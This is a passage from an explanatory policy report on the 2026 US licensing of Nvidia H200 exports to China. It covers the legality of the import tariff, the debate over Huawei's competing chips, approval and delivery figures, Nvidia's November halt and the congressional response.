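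The tariff gives the government a better answer to both objections. Customs officers collect the money when a chip arrives in the United States, under a law unrelated to export licenses, and an H200 made in the United States could go to China without incurring the tariff. The two January documents also keep the tariff separate from exports to China, since the proclamation doesn't mention China and the BIS rule doesn't mention the 25%. Reason (2026), a libertarian magazine, called the import tax an apparent "constitutional workaround".

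The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), a legal analysis for Congress, found good arguments on both sides and did not predict how a court would rule. There appear to be no earlier rulings on the ban on fees. A court could read "in connection with" to cover a charge under another law if exporters had to pay it to use their licenses.

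The new route through the United States also weakens the government's position on the Export Clause. The H200s now leave for China from the United States, so the government can no longer argue that they come from Taiwan. Because they enter the country only for a test that BIS requires before export, a court could conclude that the tariff falls on goods already being exported. The test is the weakest part of the arrangement, because a laboratory in Taiwan could measure a chip's performance just as well. The government could reply that it can supervise a laboratory more easily in the United States.

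It is also unclear whether Section 232 allows this tariff. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that the law allows a president to charge license fees on imports, and in February 2026, while striking down other Trump tariffs, it observed that Section 232 authorizes duties. But a tariff under Section 232 has to "adjust" imports that threaten national security. The proclamation's stated concern is that the United States fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it needs, yet it exempts chips for American data centers, research, startups, consumer products, industry and government, which are the imports that create the dependence. The timing also raises doubts, since the Commerce Department sent Trump its findings on December 22, two weeks after he had announced the 25%. The Congressional Research Service suggested that a court might see the policy as "adjusting imports to impose tariffs" rather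 than imposing tariffs to adjust imports.

Dong argues that the tariff can apply only to chips bound for China, but a gap in the exemptions helps the government's case. The proclamation defines a US data center as one that needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI. An established company that imports H200s for a smaller commercial data center does not clearly qualify for any of the listed exemptions, though the commerce secretary can add others. If some American buyers pay, the government can more plausibly call the charge an ordinary import tariff. The critics' description is more accurate if the charge is paid only on chips for export. The Supreme Court has said that it judges a tax by how it works in practice, whatever the government calls it.

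### Lawsuits

As of March 2026, the Congressional Research Service knew of only one lawsuit connected with the payments. Two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in Delaware in January, arguing that the 2018 law forbids the payments. They asked for company records but did not ask the court to stop them. No direct challenge to the payments appears to have followed.

Nvidia and AMD have the clearest injury because they make the payments, but they have little reason to sue, since the government could refuse the licenses if they won. Their Chinese customers are in much the same position, because they would probably rather pay more than lose access to the chips.

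Dong, who works for the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, argues that many others could sue, including rival chipmakers such as Huawei, cloud companies that rent computing power to Chinese customers, American AI developers, and buyers whose own orders might be delayed. Each would have to show a court that the payment caused its injury and that a ruling could remedy it. Dong argues that the government would not have granted the licenses without the payment. That is plausible given Trump's remarks, but a court might doubt that striking down the payment would end the sales, since the administration could keep granting licenses and give up the money.

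A state that taxes Nvidia's profits, such as California, avoids this problem because its complaint would be about the payment itself. If Nvidia cannot pass the whole cost on to its customers, its taxable income falls, and so does the state tax it owes. The state would still have to show that it had lost a specific amount of revenue, which would depend on how its tax law treats Nvidia's sales abroad.

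## The dispute over H200 sales and what happened to the licenses

Supporters and opponents of the H200 sales both said they wanted to protect America's lead in AI. They disagreed mainly about how well China could manage without Nvidia. In 2026, BIS approved hundreds of thousands of chips but Beijing let in only a small fraction of them, which complicated both arguments.

### The case for selling

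The Trump administration's main argument was that a ban would cost Nvidia sales without holding China back, because Chinese companies could get the same computing power from Huawei. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that officials saw little added security risk in the H200 because Huawei already sold AI systems with comparable performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release on the January rule, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), gives the purpose of the sales as "to strengthen national security".

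Nvidia argues that every H200 sold in China delays Huawei's ability to compete abroad. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving their code to Huawei's chips takes work. Chinese developers who cannot buy Nvidia chips have to do that work, and they improve Huawei's tools along the way. Huawei could then offer foreign customers a cheaper chip with mature software.

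Supporters also say that Chinese revenue pays for American research. Huang told investors in August 2025 that China could be worth about $50 billion to Nvidia that year if it could offer competitive products there. But Nvidia has since grown so fast that this sum matters less. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter ending October 25, 2026, and at that rate $50 billion is about 11% of a year's sales. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China in that quarter, about 2% of its revenue.

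### The case against selling

Opponents of the sales point to China's shortage of computing power. In a December 2025 report on Hopper chips, the Institute for Progress estimated that without exports or smuggling, the US would get 21 to 49 times as much computing power as China from chips made in 2026. With unrestricted H200 exports, it estimated that the US would get only 1.2 to 6.7 times as much. The ranges are wide because the results depend on how many chips China buys and whether developers use 4-bit numbers, which favor Blackwell chips over the H200. The 1.2 figure also assumes more sales than either government later allowed.

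The other objection concerns military use, which BIS raised in its 2022 and 2023 rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) described the January rule as trading "strict exclusion for managed access" and questioned whether BIS could enforce it. Huang has argued that the Chinese military would avoid American chips because Washington could cut off the supply at any time. That may be true of weapons programs that need a supplier for decades, but it is less convincing for a contractor that needs to train one model this year.

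### How Huawei's products compare

Huawei's leading AI chip when Trump made his decision was the Ascend 910C. The figures for it below are SemiAnalysis estimates from April 2025.

| | H20 | Ascend 910C | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trillion operations per second at 16 bits | 148 | 780 | 989.5 |
| TPP | 2,368 | 12,480 | 15,832 |
| Memory | 96 GB | 128 GB | 141 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB/s | 3.2 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s |

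The H200 has a modest lead over Huawei's 910C, with 27% more computing power and 50% more memory bandwidth. The H20 had less than a fifth of the 910C's computing power, so the argument that Huawei already offered a chip as good was much stronger for the H20 than for the H200. The Institute for Progress noted that Huawei did not plan a chip to match the H200 until late 2027.

Officials were thinking of whole systems, where Huawei does better. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 of the 910Cs and performs about 300,000 trillion operations a second at 16 bits. SemiAnalysis compared it with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a system of 72 Blackwell chips that performs about 180,000 trillion. Huawei's system is about 1.7 times as fast, but it has more than five times as many chips and draws nearly four times the power. A standard H200 server links only eight chips by NVLink, so a buyer would need about 38 servers,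 joined by a slower network, to match one CloudMatrix. The claim of comparable performance holds for a single system, provided the customer has enough electricity and Huawei can make enough chips.

The two sides disagree most about how many chips Huawei can make. According to Bloomberg, officials believed Huawei could make a few million 910Cs in 2026. Six months earlier, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of BIS, had told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025. Among the critics, the Institute for Progress put Huawei's 2026 output at no more than 160,000 B300 equivalents, equal in TPP to about 770,000 of the 910Cs.

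Prices in China support the critics. A Reuters story, AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), cited a person who said mainland sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan for an eight-chip H200 server by the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier. A university procurement result from the same month listed H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, or more than $60,000, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). Reuters also reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered over 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia graphics card that complies with the export limits. Companies with plenty of equivalent Chinese chips would have little reason to pay such prices or order weaker Nvidia cards. But some of the premium may reflect a preference for CUDA, and supporters of the sales want to preserve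 that preference.

### Approvals and Beijing's import limits

Weak demand did not hold up H200 sales to China. Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered about two million H200s by January 2026, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China*. Reuters reported that month that China had agreed to import several hundred thousand, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*.

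By May the US had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, with Lenovo and Foxconn as distributors, but Nvidia had not delivered any. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Beijing was blocking purchases to protect its own chip industry, according to The Decoder's *Ten Chinese firms including ByteDance reportedly get US clearance for AI chips*.

The full extent of the approvals became public only on November 19, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee disclosed the license records in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million chips. By May 11, BIS had approved 879,868 across 21 applications, according to *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026), an Associated Press story published by PBS News. That total includes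 both Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X.

| Buyer | Chips approved | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent and its subsidiaries | 150,000 | 17.0% |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 8.5% |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 4.9% |
| BYD | 4,000 | 0.5% |
| All others | 607,868 | 69.1% |

Tencent's total is twice the reported limit per buyer, perhaps because its subsidiaries counted separately.

The approvals were large relative to China's own chip production. If all the approved chips were H200s, they would have the same total processing performance (TPP) as about 232,000 B300s. The Institute for Progress had expected Chinese companies to produce 167,000 B300 equivalents in all of 2026. Full delivery would therefore have more than doubled China's new supply for the year, even though BIS had approved only about a quarter of the chips requested.

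On July 14 Kessler told the House committee that "very few" chips, a "trivial" quantity, had gone to mainland China or Hong Kong, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. Beijing began to relax its position that month. Chinese officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training, according to a report by The Information that Reuters later summarized. Total permissions might come to fewer than 200,000 chips, and officials wanted companies to favor Chinese chips for running finished models. Beijing was thus rationing the H200 for training, where its companies most needed it, and keeping the rest of the market for Huawei and other domestic suppliers.

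In August ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 H200s each, according to a Financial Times report summarized in *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* (Moon, 2026). Most of the chips that the US allowed each company to buy had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). In practice that meant keeping them in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 600,000 of them would need up to 420 megawatts before cooling.

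Reuters reported in early November, citing two people familiar with the matter, that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong. By then, several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, and small quantities had also reached the mainland through intermediaries.

### The November halt

On November 17, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, Reuters reported.

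Beijing's limits alone would be reason enough to stop, since Nvidia had little to gain from sending more chips to customers who could not import them. Nvidia was also under pressure in Washington. Huang had resigned the week before, amid questions about his ties to an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that gives Chinese firms remote access to advanced chips. BIS issued its rule on such access the day before Kress spoke. But no one has reported that the government ordered Nvidia to stop, and the company said it had stopped despite having licenses.

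China remained a substantial market for Nvidia's other products. Customers in China and Hong Kong generated about 9.5% of Nvidia's revenue, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). That would be about $11 billion for the quarter, with licensed Hopper chips making up less than 25% of it.

### Whether the figures fit together

Commentators often treated approvals, sales and deliveries as the same thing. The figures for each are far apart.

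| Stage | H200s and equivalents | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD requested | more than 3.4 million | to May 11 |
| BIS approved | 879,868 | to May 11 |
| Nvidia sold | about 96,000, at an assumed $25,000 each | quarter to October 25 |
| Companies received on the mainland | about 10,000 each for several firms | to early November |
| Waiting in Hong Kong | about 600,000 | early November |

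The sales and delivery figures are compatible. If five companies had each received 10,000 chips, the mainland would have had 50,000 of the 96,000 that Nvidia sold, and the rest could have been in Hong Kong. A higher price would narrow the gap, because $2.4 billion buys only 60,000 chips at $40,000 each.

The Hong Kong stockpile is much harder to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. Kessler's testimony implies that nearly all of it arrived after mid-July. If Nvidia had sold those 600,000 chips in the quarter to October 25, its $2.4 billion would come to $4,000 per chip, less than half the price of an H20. Nvidia or its distributors might still have owned most of the chips, leaving the company no revenue to report. But the 25% tariff on 600,000 licensed chips, at a customs value of $20,000 each, would be $3 billion, which is a lot to pay on unsold stock.

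Some of the chips may have reached Hong Kong outside the licensing program, or the estimate may be too high. The estimate is within the number BIS approved, but it comes from two unnamed people, and Nvidia described its own shipments as "limited". The sales figure comes from Nvidia's accounts and is more reliable.

### Approvals for companies on the Pentagon's list

The approvals for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD drew the most criticism, because all four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it "astonishing" that over 30% of the chips sent to China had gone to companies on the list, according to another Reuters story, published by AsiaOne as *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). He doubted that the Commerce Department had done a serious security review.

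The four companies' approvals come to 31% of the total, though these are approvals, not shipments. The Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD to its list on June 8, as ABC News' *Pentagon adds tech giant Alibaba, electric car maker BYD* (2026) reported, four weeks after the date of the approval records. Only Tencent, listed since January 2025, was on it when BIS approved its chips. Counting only companies listed at the time of approval lowers the share to 17%.

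The later date is only a partial defense of the approvals. Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that the Pentagon had already told lawmakers the three companies belonged on the list. BIS says several agencies take part in licensing decisions, and the Pentagon is normally one of them, so the government had this information when it approved the sales. It was still free to approve them, because the list keeps companies out of US defense contracts but does not bar them from buying American chips. The list also includes firms that the Pentagon links to China's defense industry only through a government ministry.

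Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House committee, raised a separate concern about two companies named in Nvidia's applications, Maginfra and New Matrix, which he called suspected "smuggling fronts". The New York Times had found that the companies had empty offices and connections to sanctioned firms. Mast did not say that BIS had approved sales involving them. The committee said that every application from Nvidia and AMD had listed the risk of diversion as low, which suggests that BIS could learn very little from the rating.

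Kessler pushed BIS staff to speed up H200 approvals, three people with knowledge of the matter told The Information (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). Gregory Meeks, the committee's top Democrat, said the agency seemed to approve licenses "with little scrutiny".

BIS pointed to the conditions in the January rule and said it had told Congress about its rejections as well as its approvals. Nvidia said the process had taken more than half a year and that its shipments were legal. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, thought approving about one in four of the chips requested did not look careless. The ratio is weak evidence either way, because companies that expect their requests to be cut can ask for more than they need. It would be better to judge BIS by what it checked about each buyer, but the approval totals do not include that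 information.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended the policy on November 20. "The proper chip restrictions are in place," he told CNBC. He said the government had curtailed remote access, and he saw no need for further limits on older Nvidia chips. But the administration was not united. PBS News reported that Bessent had also accused Lutnick of failing to keep Nvidia chips from China.

### The response in Congress

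Mast had been trying to give Congress a say in chip exports since the H200 decision. His AI Overwatch Act would treat exports of advanced chips to China and other adversaries somewhat like arms sales. The administration would have to notify Congress before a license took effect, and lawmakers would have 30 days to review it and could block it with a joint resolution. The bill would also ban sales of Blackwell chips to China for two years.

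The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January 2026. The White House objected that it would weaken the president's authority. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, publicly agreed with a social media post that blamed the bill on Trump's political opponents, though Republicans on the committee broadly supported it.

Of the two main provisions, the Blackwell ban is stronger because it would bind the administration directly. Under the review provision, Congress would usually need two-thirds of both chambers to stop a license that the White House wanted, because a president can veto a joint resolution. The review would mostly delay licenses and publicize them, although had it been in force, lawmakers would have learned of the 879,868 chips before the licenses took effect instead of six months afterwards.

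The bill had not become law by November 2026, when Congress was still negotiating over a ban on Blackwell sales. Meanwhile, Mast's committee voted to publish the license records under the Export Control Reform Act, which allows disclosure when secrecy would harm the national interest. The Senate Banking Committee got Huang and Lutnick to agree to testify.
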